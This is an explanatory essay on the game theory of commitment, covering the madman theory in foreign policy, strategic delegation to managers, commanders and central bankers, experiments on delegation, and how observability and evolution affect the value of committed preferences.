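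Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who demands something from another state and threatens war if it refuses. If war would be disastrous for both, an ordinary leader's threat sounds empty. Ellsberg argued that the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". He might be unpredictable, so that the other side thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he might be entirely predictable but have unusual preferences, such as not caring about the costs of war.

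A very small chance of madness can matter when war is bad enough. Suppose that a state would lose 10 units by giving in and 2,000 in a war. If refusing carries a 1% chance of war, the state would lose 20 on average by refusing, so it should give in. If it would lose only 200 in a war, its average loss from refusing would be 2, so it should refuse.

Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, and he didn't believe it had influenced Richard Nixon. But Nixon had the same idea and gave it its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". His officials would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, couldn't be restrained when angry and had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging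 for peace.

McManus reports that Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied nuclear threats, found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to follow through. These failures show how hard it is to establish a reputation for madness, but not whether it would have been useful once established.

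### Threats and assurances

If a leader convinces others that he is mad, they may not believe his promises. Schelling thought that a coercive threat needs an assurance of peace if the target complies, and Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer has trouble giving one. If he is 1% likely to attack no matter what, a state that has just given him what he wanted still faces that risk.

Let *W* be what war would cost the threatened state and *C* what giving in would cost it. If the chance of an attack is *r* when it refuses and *s* when it complies, it should comply only if

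(*r* − *s*)*W* > *C*

Seeming mad therefore helps a leader only if it raises *r* by more than it raises *s*. Suppose *W* is 100 and *C* is 10.

| How the leader seems | Attacks if it refuses | Attacks if it complies | Refusing costs | Complying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 5% | 0% | 5 | 10 |
| Mad about one issue | 30% | 0% | 30 | 10 |
| Mad about everything | 60% | 55% | 60 | 65 |

The state should give in only to the leader whose madness is limited to one issue. The leader who is mad about everything makes the most believable threat, but the state may as well fight him, because it will probably have to even if it gives in now.

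McManus divides perceived madness along similar lines. She first separates leaders who seem to calculate rationally from extreme preferences from those who seem to act on something other than consequences, such as rage. She then separates madness limited to particular issues or provocations, which she calls situational, from madness that runs through everything a leader does, which she calls dispositional. (In her usage, a man who retaliates only when someone wrongs him is situational, although vengefulness is a disposition in the ordinary sense.)

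She argues that situational extreme preferences should help a leader most. If he would accept any losses to gain one province, his neighbours can believe his threat and still hope for peace once he has the province. A leader who flies into a rage when provoked may also gain, but less, because some opponents who would give in if war were certain will resist if it is only possible. Dispositional madness of either type should harm a leader, because opponents who expect endless demands may prefer to fight now, before he gets stronger.

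The most useful type is also the one that needn't be irrational, since a leader whose goals look strange to others may still correctly work out how to achieve them.

McManus's example is Adolf Hitler's demand in 1938 for the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad" that September, but he and the French still gave way. McManus argues that a crucial reason was the belief, or at least the hope, that Hitler's extreme aims went no further than uniting Germans. Hitler got the Sudetenland by seeming less dangerous in general than he was, as he showed by occupying Prague the following March.

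McManus matches each of her other types with one leader: Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush, and Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan. Her four cases illustrate the theory but are too few to establish it, and she acknowledges that other factors, such as the adversaries' resolve, affected the outcomes.

### What happened to leaders who seemed mad

McManus also carried out the first large statistical test of the madman theory. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), she used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness. She tested whether other states were less likely to start military disputes with leaders who seemed mad, and whether they were less likely to fight back when such a leader started one. McManus (2020) corrected an error in the article's measure of military strength, and the correction changed the numbers and some of the conclusions.

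The corrected data on deterrence contain 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders for up to about a year. The first leader started a dispute with the second in 0.7% of them. For a pair with this average risk, the estimates imply a rise to about 6% if the second leader had a strong reputation for madness, and to about 1.1% if the reputation was slight.

This is the opposite of what the avenger's story suggests. Other states may attack a leader who seems mad because they fear he will attack them first. The causation could also run the other way if journalists call a leader mad because his country is always in disputes. McManus controls for both leaders' recent disputes, and the result holds in almost all the alternative versions she tried, but such controls can't settle the question. A few leaders also strongly influence the result. Saddam Hussein is one of the pair in 12 of the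 20 most influential observations.

Her other test covers 759 disputes. The target responded with its own military action in 42% of them, and was more likely to do so if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. The estimate implies a rise from 42% to about 59% for a dispute with average risk. This evidence is weaker, because leaders with strong reputations started only about 14 of the disputes. The effect also disappears in some alternative versions of the test, including one that excludes disputes where the leader wasn't trying to change the status quo.

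A slight reputation for madness had no clear effect on the average dispute. But it made resistance less likely when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength. McManus points out that most of us don't think of militarily weak, slightly odd leaders when we speak of madmen.

She thinks assurances explain the pattern. The leader of a weak country can do little to enforce further demands, so his opponent can give in without much worry. But a powerful leader who seems mad could accept a concession and then demand more. In the 759 disputes, a strong reputation for madness did more harm the stronger the leader's country was relative to its opponent, which supports her explanation. The pattern doesn't appear in the deterrence data, though, and she describes the support for this hypothesis as mixed.

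Her results don't show that threats from mad leaders lack credibility. A target that fights back may believe the threat but expect to be attacked whatever it does. Her results also don't refute the claim that a man known to take revenge is safer than one who always yields. Such a man only retaliates, whereas news reports that call a leader crazy may reflect a much broader fear of what he will do unprovoked.

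The strategy has become fashionable again. Latham (2026) writes in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* that the White House and others now seem to regard unpredictability as an asset in foreign policy. Donald Trump said in 2016 that the United States needed to be unpredictable. In 2019 he noted that people had called his approach to North Korea "crazy", and he credited it with bringing that country to the bargaining table. His claim is poor evidence that the strategy works, because it is his own account of why North Korea agreed to talk, and agreeing to talk is not the same as making concessions.

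In April 2026, during the war with Iran, officials told the Wall Street Journal that the president had written "Praise be to Allah" in one of his most inflammatory posts to appear unstable (Ghosh 2026, *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For*). Ghosh thinks the intended audience was American. Explaining the strategy may reassure voters who don't want a man who seems mad in charge of nuclear weapons. But the Iranian government can read American newspapers too, and once officials have said that a leader is only pretending to be unstable, his next outburst is weaker evidence that he really is.

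## Hiring a delegate whose aims differ from one's own

Opponents may see through a leader who only pretends to be unstable. He could avoid the pretence, and stay sane himself, by handing the decision to somebody who really would fight. This is a case of strategic delegation, which means choosing a delegate whose goals differ from one's own in order to change how third parties behave.

### Two uses of a bargaining agent

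*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes two ways a principal can commit herself through a bargaining agent. She can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, or she can bring in someone with his own reasons to hold firm.

Schelling used the $20,000 house again to illustrate fixed instructions. A board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he can take the $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent doesn't need to be stubborn, because he has no authority to offer more. A principal can get the same effect by sending a messenger so far away that she can't reach him before the deadline.

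Governments can also bargain through delegates who aren't free to concede. If American officials negotiate under a law that Congress won't meet in time to change, their foreign partners can see that they can't offer more than the law allows. Officials who are free to make the best deal they can may find it harder to hold any position, because their partners expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail.

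An agent with fixed instructions can't use what he learns. Suppose the seller would never accept less than $17,000. A buyer free to negotiate would pay that and still gain $3,000, but the board's agent would fail to buy the house. Schelling warned that such commitments always risk demanding more than the other side can concede.

A delegate with incentives of his own can still use his judgment. Schelling's example is car insurance. If taking an accident claim to court would cost a driver $1,800 and bring him $1,500 on average, nobody needs to take his threat to sue seriously. His insurance company would also lose $300 by suing, but it will have to settle many later accidents, and a reputation for backing down would cost it far more than that. Its threat to sue is therefore credible, and the driver, who has only one claim to settle, benefits by letting the company handle it.

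### Impulsive allies and bold commanders

Schelling later applied the idea to nuclear deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He observed that a government can sometimes get "a little credit" for not having everything under control, for example by teaming up with an impulsive ally. Some people had seriously suggested giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, arguing that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them early in a war and that Soviet leaders knew this.

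Others proposed giving regional commanders authority over nuclear weapons in peacetime, which became an issue in the American presidential campaign of 1964. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness in a crisis, or at least to give the enemy that impression. Even sending a senior officer to Berlin or Saigon could suggest that the decision now lay with someone whom political inhibitions would not restrain.

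Suppose the defender in the running example hands his decision to a commander who thinks surrender so shameful that he values yielding at 0 and fighting at 1. The commander will therefore fight if challenged. The defender then gets the same payoffs as if he were an avenger himself, so the appointment is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a third of challenges.

A president who appoints a fierce commander can make a threat more convincing without changing his own temperament, so he can stay calm about everything else. Schelling wrote that becoming fanatical or impetuous would be a great sacrifice to make for a convincing threat. But the president also has to live with what the commander does. The threat is weaker if he can take the authority back at the last minute, because his enemies will expect him to. If he can't, he may be unable to prevent a war that he would have stopped.

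Schelling had doubts about relying on impetuosity at all. He argued that a government that has to appear responsible can hardly look impetuous forever. He thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to be able to arrange threats that don't depend on guesses about a president's temper.

### Paying a manager to sell too much

Economists worked out the mathematics of strategic delegation by studying firms. John Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Steven Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Management Incentives*, published closely related models. Each has two stages:

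1. The owners of competing firms decide how to pay their managers. The owners themselves care only about profit.
2. The managers learn each other's contracts and then compete.

Fershtman and Judd let an owner reward her manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If α is the weight on profit, he tries to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue

Since profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as revenue − α × cost. A manager whose contract puts a weight of 0.7 on profit therefore treats a unit that costs 40 as if it cost 28, so he wants to sell more.

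Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If one firm makes *q* units, the most profitable output for the other is (60 − *q*)/2. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 20 units. The price is then 60, so each firm earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

The first owner would do better if her firm made 30. The rival's best response would be to cut its output to 15, so the price would be 55 and she would earn 15 × 30 = 450. But her profit-maximising manager can't credibly threaten to make 30. If the rival made only 15, he would do best to make 22.5, and the rival's manager knows that. Like the rational defender, her manager would like others to believe in a plan that he wouldn't carry out.

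She can solve this by giving her manager a contract that puts a weight of 0.625 on profit and 0.375 on revenue. He then treats each unit as if it cost 25, so his best response to a rival making 15 units is to make 30. The rival's manager sees the contract and cuts his output.

| Who rewards sales | First firm makes | Second firm makes | Price | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
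| Neither owner | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| First owner only | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both owners | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

### Why both owners do it

The second owner won't accept a profit of 225 if she can change her own manager's contract. When both owners choose the contract that is best for them given the other's, each contract puts a weight of 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on revenue. Each firm produces 24 units and earns 288, which is 112 less than if both managers had maximised profit.

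If one owner goes back to rewarding profit alone, her manager cuts his output to 16, the rival's manager raises his to 28, and she earns 256 instead of 288. If her rival had been rewarding profit alone, she would have earned 448 with the 0.7 contract, but only 400 if she had also rewarded profit alone. So of these two contracts, the one that rewards sales is better for each owner, whatever the other does.

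Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has a choice that is better for it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had made it. Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52.

The dilemma arises only when a firm has a few rivals. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so she wants her manager to maximise profit. In a market with many firms, no single rival's response matters much, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight on profit approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. With the same demand and costs, the weight would be about 0.87 with ten firms and 0.97 with fifty.

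Fershtman and Judd agree that if everyone knew the demand in advance, the owners could escape by ordering their managers to make exactly 20 units. If one manager has to make 20 whatever happens, the other owner gains nothing by making hers more aggressive, so two such orders would also be an equilibrium. But owners usually write contracts before they know how strong demand will be, and they want their managers to respond to it. A manager who can do that will also respond to his rival, which the rival's owner can exploit.

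### When firms compete on price

The best kind of manager is different if firms choose prices and let customers decide how much to buy. Committing to a large output makes a rival produce less, but committing to a low price makes the rival cut its price too, which hurts both firms. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, since the rival can then keep its own price up.

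Suppose two firms make slightly different products at a cost of 40 per unit. Each sells 106 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Two profit-maximising managers would both charge 62, sell 44 units and earn a profit of 968. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, each owner instead bases her manager's pay on 1.075 times profit minus 0.075 times revenue. The penalty on revenue leads him to set the price as if each unit cost 43. Both managers then charge 64, sell 42 units and earn a profit of 1,008.

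This time both owners gain, and their customers pay higher prices. An owner gains even if she is the only one who doesn't reward profit alone, but her rival gains more. With her best contract, she would earn about 972, while a rival who rewarded profit alone would earn about 1,003 by also raising the price but keeping it slightly below hers.

The two cases show that no temperament is useful to a principal in every situation. A manager who loves to sell helps the owner if he makes her rivals retreat, but hurts her if he starts a price war. She has to know how her rivals will respond before she can tell what kind of manager she wants.

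### Bonuses for market share

Some companies write contracts that resemble these. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, examined American companies' reports to their shareholders. General Motors had tied its annual bonuses for 2003 partly to market share, and Ford had a similar formula. Market share was also one factor in pay at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Ritz connects these incentives to the discounts that were reducing profits in the car industry. In June 2005, General Motors offered American buyers an average of $7,032 off each vehicle.

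In Ritz's own model, owners have a reason to base a manager's bonus on market share rather than revenue. Rewarding market share makes the manager aggressive and also harder for rivals to influence, since he is less willing to cut output when they expand. The owners still end up in a prisoner's dilemma, though a milder one.

Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective. A boom in car sales raises the profit of good and bad managers alike, so a board might instead have used market share to judge whether its managers had done better than their competitors'. The same contracts also rewarded profit, and it would be hard to tell from a company's report how much of the bonus was meant to frighten rivals.

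Economists have since used strategic delegation to study many other decisions, including mergers, research spending, political competition and climate policy (Potters and Yang, 2019, *Delegation with complements and substitutes*).

### The conservative central banker

A principal may also need a delegate to protect her from her own later temptation. Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that a government could do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does.

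Employers and unions set wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is higher than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. So once wages are set, the government is tempted to create more inflation than people expected. But employers and unions can foresee this and set higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

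Suppose employment is normally 2 points below the government's target, and each point of unexpected inflation raises it by 1 point. The government measures its loss as the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall in employment. If expected and actual inflation are both zero, its loss is 0 + 4 = 4. But while people expect no inflation, the government can cut its loss to 1 + 1 = 2 by creating 1% inflation, so people don't believe a promise of no inflation. Expected and actual inflation both settle at 2%, where the government no longer gains by surprising people, and its loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

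Suppose the government appoints a central banker who gives employment only half as much weight as the government does. He is less tempted to raise inflation, so expected inflation settles at 1%. By the government's own measure, its loss is now 1 + 4 = 5. If the banker cared only about inflation, inflation would be zero and the government's loss would fall to 4.

That last banker, who cares only about inflation, is less appealing once the economy suffers shocks that nobody could foresee when setting wages. Suppose that after wages are set, there is an equal chance of a recession that lowers employment by 3 points or a boom that raises it by 3 points. That banker does nothing about either. The more moderate one allows 2% inflation in the recession and none in the boom, which offsets part of the shock.

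| Weight the banker gives employment | Average inflation | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the government | 2% | 12.5 |
| Half as much | 1% | 10 |
| None | 0% | 13 |

The government does best with a banker who disagrees with it moderately. A banker with exactly the same goals would face the same temptation, and employers and unions know it. The government also must not be able to overrule the banker after wages are set, since that is when it will want to.

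Unlike the commander, the banker doesn't have to frighten anybody. The people who set wages only want to avoid being fooled, not to take anything from the government, and he gives them less reason to protect themselves.

### Delegates in the laboratory

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested whether owners choose aggressive contracts. They had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in pairs of competing firms. In each of 15 simulated years, each owner chose either a contract that rewarded profit alone or one that added a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both owners' choices, and then each manager chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

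The market in the experiment was equivalent to the one in the worked example. A weight of 0.3 on revenue amounts to a bonus of 0.3 × 40 = 12 for each unit sold, the same as in the experiment, and the predicted outputs and profits are also the same. In theory, every owner should have chosen the bonus.

Most owners didn't choose the bonus. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, which differed in whether the same firms stayed together and in how often managers chose an output. The table shows the share of owners' decisions in favour of the bonus and the managers' average outputs when the two owners had chosen different contracts.

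| Version | Owners chose the bonus | Manager without bonus made (theory: 16) | Manager with bonus made (theory: 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival throughout, four outputs a year | 17.8% | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four outputs a year | 16.1% | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one output a year | 26.7% | 20.6 | 26.3 |

Huck and colleagues think cooperation between owners to avoid the prisoner's dilemma explains part of the result. But people in such experiments usually cooperate less over time, whereas every owner rejected the bonus in the last five years of the version with a new rival each year and four outputs.

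The managers' behaviour explains more. Managers without a bonus were predicted to cut their output when they faced an aggressive rival, but they kept it high. In the version with the same rival throughout, an owner who was the only one to choose the bonus earned about 293 on average, instead of the predicted 448. When neither owner chose it, each earned roughly 420, judging by the average outputs. Given how managers actually behaved, rewarding profit alone was the better choice in all three versions, whatever the other owner did.

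The managers who refused to retreat acted much like threat-ignorers. They gave up some income in a market where a rival had already become aggressive, and their refusal made it pointless for owners to hire aggressive managers. They may still have been rational. Huck and colleagues suggest that they disliked ending up with less than their rivals, and if they cared enough about that, they may have chosen well by their own goals. Huck and colleagues also suggest that the theory might predict behavior better if the firms had unequal costs, since some inequality would then be unavoidable.

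A later experiment was more favourable to the theory, but only in part. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), owners could reward their managers either for revenue or for doing well relative to the rival firm. They strongly preferred the second kind of contract, as the theory predicted. But the managers' output didn't respond to the type of contract or its terms, so the incentives had little of the effect that would have justified using them.

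Delegates can also help in ways unrelated to commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, used the ultimatum game, the same kind of take-it-or-leave-it split that Reed and DeScioli used to study anger. Some proposers made their offer through a delegate, whom they openly paid in a way that encouraged unfair offers. The proposer's share went up whether using a delegate was required or optional.

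The delegate didn't make her offer any firmer, because an offer in this game is final whoever makes it. Huck and colleagues mention another possible reason. Rejecting an unfair offer also hurts the delegate, so a responder who would gladly punish a greedy proposer may hesitate.

Responders did not share this benefit. In theory, a responder could gain from a delegate known to reject low offers, but Fershtman and Gneezy found that unobserved delegation lowered her share. People expected her delegate to be more willing than she was to accept a low offer.

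Schelling's fixed instructions may also work less mechanically than he supposed. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes an experiment in which proposers set limits on what an intermediary could offer. The limits ruled out some offers, but intermediaries otherwise treated them much like a suggestion they were free to ignore. A principal who sets a limit may therefore also be telling her delegate what she hopes for, even if she only meant to stop him from going too far.

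### Whether these delegates are irrational

All of these delegates can be acting rationally, given their own goals. The manager who makes 30 units is maximising his pay, and the central banker who tolerates unemployment is getting the low inflation he wants. The insurance company sues because it values its reputation more than the cost of a trial. Even the commander who prefers war to shame may be choosing correctly given his goals, however terrible they are.

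A principal who hires a delegate with a different goal still needs the delegate to pursue that goal competently. Suppose the manager with the sales bonus miscalculates and makes 36 units instead of 30. If the rival makes 15, the price falls to 49 and the owner earns 324 instead of 450. Even if the rival foresees the mistake and cuts its output to 12, the owner earns only 432.

Ritz points out that a manager's biases can substitute for a contract that rewards something other than profit. Suppose an owner hires an irrational manager who wrongly believes, whatever the accounts show, that each unit costs 25. If the rival's manager knows about this belief, the biased manager will produce 30 units while trying to maximise profit, and the owner will earn 450 without paying for sales.

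But only some mistakes help the owner. If the manager believed that each unit cost 55, he would make only 10 units and the rival would make 25. The owner would then earn 250, instead of the 400 she would get with an ordinary manager. The manager's mistake would also affect decisions that no rival observes, such as whether to build another factory. An owner can limit a sales bonus to one market and end it when her rival goes out of business, but she can't easily limit or end a manager's false belief.

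The argument that a principal should want a rational delegate assumes that nobody reacts to the kind of delegate she chooses, and this condition fails first. Because her rival does react, she also has reason to choose a delegate whose goals differ from hers, but she still has no reason to choose one who reasons badly.

The same is often true when a principal seems to need an avenger. The defender's commander, who would rather fight than yield, protects the defender as much as an avenger would, and he can still read a map and recognise a false alarm. A principal who can find such a delegate and convince her opponents of his preferences does not need an irrational one.

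## Whether others can see the disposition

A fierce commander deters challengers only if they know he is fierce. If they think he is mild, the defender who appointed him suffers the losses from his fights without deterring anyone.

If a challenger can't tell defenders apart, she must treat them all alike. Suppose three in ten defenders are avengers. She expects to gain 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 from challenging a defender at random, so she challenges everyone. The avengers get 1 and the others get 4. If six in ten were avengers, she would expect −1 and challenge no one. Each defender would then get 10, including those who would have yielded. Hidden avengers can protect a whole population if there are enough of them, but no defender gains by being one.

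But other people usually have some evidence of what a person is like, and much of the research is about how good that evidence has to be.

### Secret contracts

The owner who paid her manager to sell too much gained because the rival's manager saw the contract and cut his output. If the contract is secret, she has no reason to write it. Even if the rival cut his output to 15, she would earn 506 by paying her manager for profit alone, compared with 450 by paying him to sell too much. The rival's manager can work this out, so he doesn't cut his output, and each firm earns the ordinary 400.

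Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued more generally that if outsiders can't see the contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that this creates severe difficulties for the duopoly models of strategic delegation, since outsiders can't see most real contracts.

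Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing a manager, such as getting him to work hard, and that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause that an owner includes only to motivate her manager, or to share risk with him, may also commit him against rivals.

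For example, a firm that can't observe how hard its salespeople work may pay them commission. A rival who has never seen their contracts can still guess this, because the firm would need to pay commission even if it had no rivals. He can therefore expect its salespeople to compete hard for customers, and the firm has no reason to drop the commission secretly.

### An almost perfect view

Rivals may also get a slightly unreliable report of what someone has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, asked whether commitment keeps its value in that case. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. We can think of it as a leader who may build a large factory and a follower who then gives way or stands firm. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

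| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader doesn't build | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can see the factory, she gives way when the leader builds and stands firm when he doesn't. He gets 5 by building and 4 by not building, so he builds.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that her report is wrong. If she is certain that he will build, she will treat any report of an empty site as an error and give way regardless. But then he can get 6 by not building, so she would be wrong. If she is certain that he won't build, she will ignore reports of a factory, so he has no reason to build one. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the leader gets 4. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

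Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the example, the leader builds 99% of the time. The follower gives way when she hears that he has built. When she hears that he hasn't, the report is equally likely to be right or wrong, so she is indifferent and gives way about 49% of the time. That rate makes him indifferent between building and not building. He averages 4.99, close to the full value of commitment. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time.

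Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They found that, except in special cases, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when a little noise is added.

Real people might not reason in either way. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students in Berlin play a similar game. Each leader wrote down his choice and drew a numbered chip that determined whether the follower received a true or false report of that choice. Nobody played the same opponent twice.

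| Chance of a false report | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The researchers also ran a ten-round session with a 10% chance of error. Only 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round, but 9 of 11 did in each of the last three. A noticeable chance of error discouraged beginners, but experienced players recovered most of the advantage.

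The followers' behaviour explains this. In the noisy games, they stood firm in only 16 of the 212 cases in which they received a report that the leader had committed. They mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned to rely on that. Huck and Müller also think that the leaders' choices fit the randomising equilibrium, but they had too few reports that the leader had not committed to test the followers' part of it properly.

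A similar problem arises if the follower has to pay to see what the leader did. A follower who is already certain what the leader did won't pay even a penny to check, and the leader can exploit her failure to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of looking can remove the whole value of commitment, but that the value returns in models where players are not fully rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object to the assumption of certainty. People are rarely sure how somebody will act before seeing him do it, because they may doubt his rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any such doubt can make it worthwhile to observe him, and a leader whom others want to observe has a reason to commit.

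They also consider a leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see him. He gets 7 if he commits and she gives way, 6 if he doesn't commit and she stands firm, and 10 if he doesn't commit and she gives way anyway. Suppose she expects him to commit and so gives way even when she can't see him. Not committing would then get him 6 if she can see him and 10 if she can't. If the chance that she can see him is at least three quarters, this averages no more than 7, so he commits.

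Bagwell's argument threatens an avenger's reputation less than it threatens the factory, because challengers are unsure from the start whether a defender is an avenger. A scowl can deter them, but it has to be a more reliable sign when avengers are rarer. Suppose that 90% of avengers scowl and 10% of other defenders do. If three in ten defenders are avengers, a scowling man is an avenger with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, so challengers leave him alone. If only one in twenty is an avenger, the probability falls to 32%, and they challenge him despite the scowl.

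### A visible delegate with secret orders

A secret contract can still matter if other people can see that somebody has hired a delegate. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives him 1 and her 5. If she rejects the offer, both get 0. When she plays for herself, she accepts either offer, so he makes the low one.

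Suppose she now hires a delegate at a total cost of 1. She can make him weak by paying him for accepting any offer, or tough by paying him only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. The proposer can see the delegate but not his contract. A low offer earns the proposer 5 if the delegate is weak and 0 if he is tough, while a high offer earns 1 either way. The proposer therefore makes the high offer if he thinks the delegate is at least 80% likely to be tough. She then receives 5 and has 4 left after the cost of the delegate.

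The owner in the duopoly had a reason to switch secretly to an ordinary contract, because her manager had to produce the extra output. The responder can't gain by secretly switching to a weak delegate, because once the proposer makes a high offer, a tough delegate and a weak one both accept it.

The proposer still has to believe that the delegate is tough. There is another equilibrium in which he would assume any delegate was weak, so she doesn't hire one. Koçkesen and Ok find this assumption unreasonable. A weak delegate would leave her with 1 − 1 = 0, and she can get 1 by playing for herself, so hiring a delegate suggests that the delegate is tough. Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

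Koçkesen and Ok prove a general result for games in which people move in turn, using a similar restriction on what players may believe. If delegates are cheap enough, a principal will hire one whenever the game has a Nash equilibrium in which she gets more than she would by playing for herself and the other side chooses well at every point. The challenger-defender game qualifies because it has an equilibrium in which the challenger leaves the defender alone. The defender could therefore benefit from visibly handing his decision to a commander, even if the commander's orders are secret.

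The advantage depends on how people handle near-ties. The responder would prefer a weak delegate, who would at least take the 1, if the proposer might make a low offer by mistake, but a tough delegate if he might learn what the contract contains. Even a small chance of a leak can therefore help her, and Koçkesen and Ok use such a chance to defend their equilibrium against a stricter test.

They also warn that renegotiation can undo the commitment. Suppose the proposer makes the low offer anyway. Before the tough delegate rejects it, the responder can replace his contract with one that pays him the same fee for accepting. He loses nothing and she gains 1. The proposer can foresee this, so the delegate doesn't protect the responder. If a principal and delegate can renegotiate freely at any point and always have the same information, delegation has no commitment value, whether their contract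 is secret or public. But if rewriting the contract costs more than the 1 at stake, the threat to reject remains credible.

When both sides can hire delegates, secret contracts may even help them cooperate. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that delegates can then support outcomes that both sides prefer to the subgame perfect one.

### Which preferences spread

People don't choose their temperaments as an owner chooses a contract, but evolution might favour a useful temperament. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this, the indirect evolutionary approach, in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). In this approach, preferences guide behaviour, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, a man may take revenge because he enjoys it, but how many children he raises depends on how much food he has for them.

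Güth and Yaari found that a taste for returning harm can spread when other people can see who has it. Güth developed the idea for both complete and incomplete information in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995).

If we treat the payoffs in the running example as material ones, visible avengers multiply. When avengers are hidden and make up less than half the population, their share falls because challengers challenge everyone. Above one half, challengers challenge people only by occasional mistake, but each mistaken challenge lowers an avenger's payoff by 3 more than anyone else's. The avengers' share therefore falls slowly to one half, and challengers then begin to challenge everyone.

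Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*. When people interact in many small groups and can't observe one another's preferences, a preference for one's own material payoff is stable in most standard economic settings. Other preferences may displace it if people can observe them. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, also assumed that preferences are hidden. People may then have many different preferences, but selection leads the population to behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs.

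In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) varied how often people can see their opponents' preferences. If they always can, a stable outcome has to be efficient. Suppose everybody cheats and gets 1, although two people who cooperated would get 3 each. Newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among themselves and cheat everyone else, so they do better than the natives and spread. If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't cooperate only with one another, and the cheating is stable.

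These results mostly hold when people can almost always, or almost never, see one another's preferences. The exception is that even a very small chance of recognizing others' preferences may upset an inefficient outcome that would otherwise be stable.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, assumed that opponents observe a player's preferences and respond to them. They found that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's preferences, some amount of the distortion raises his material payoff. Selection therefore won't produce a population that simply maximises material payoffs. The result can also hold when opponents observe preferences imperfectly.

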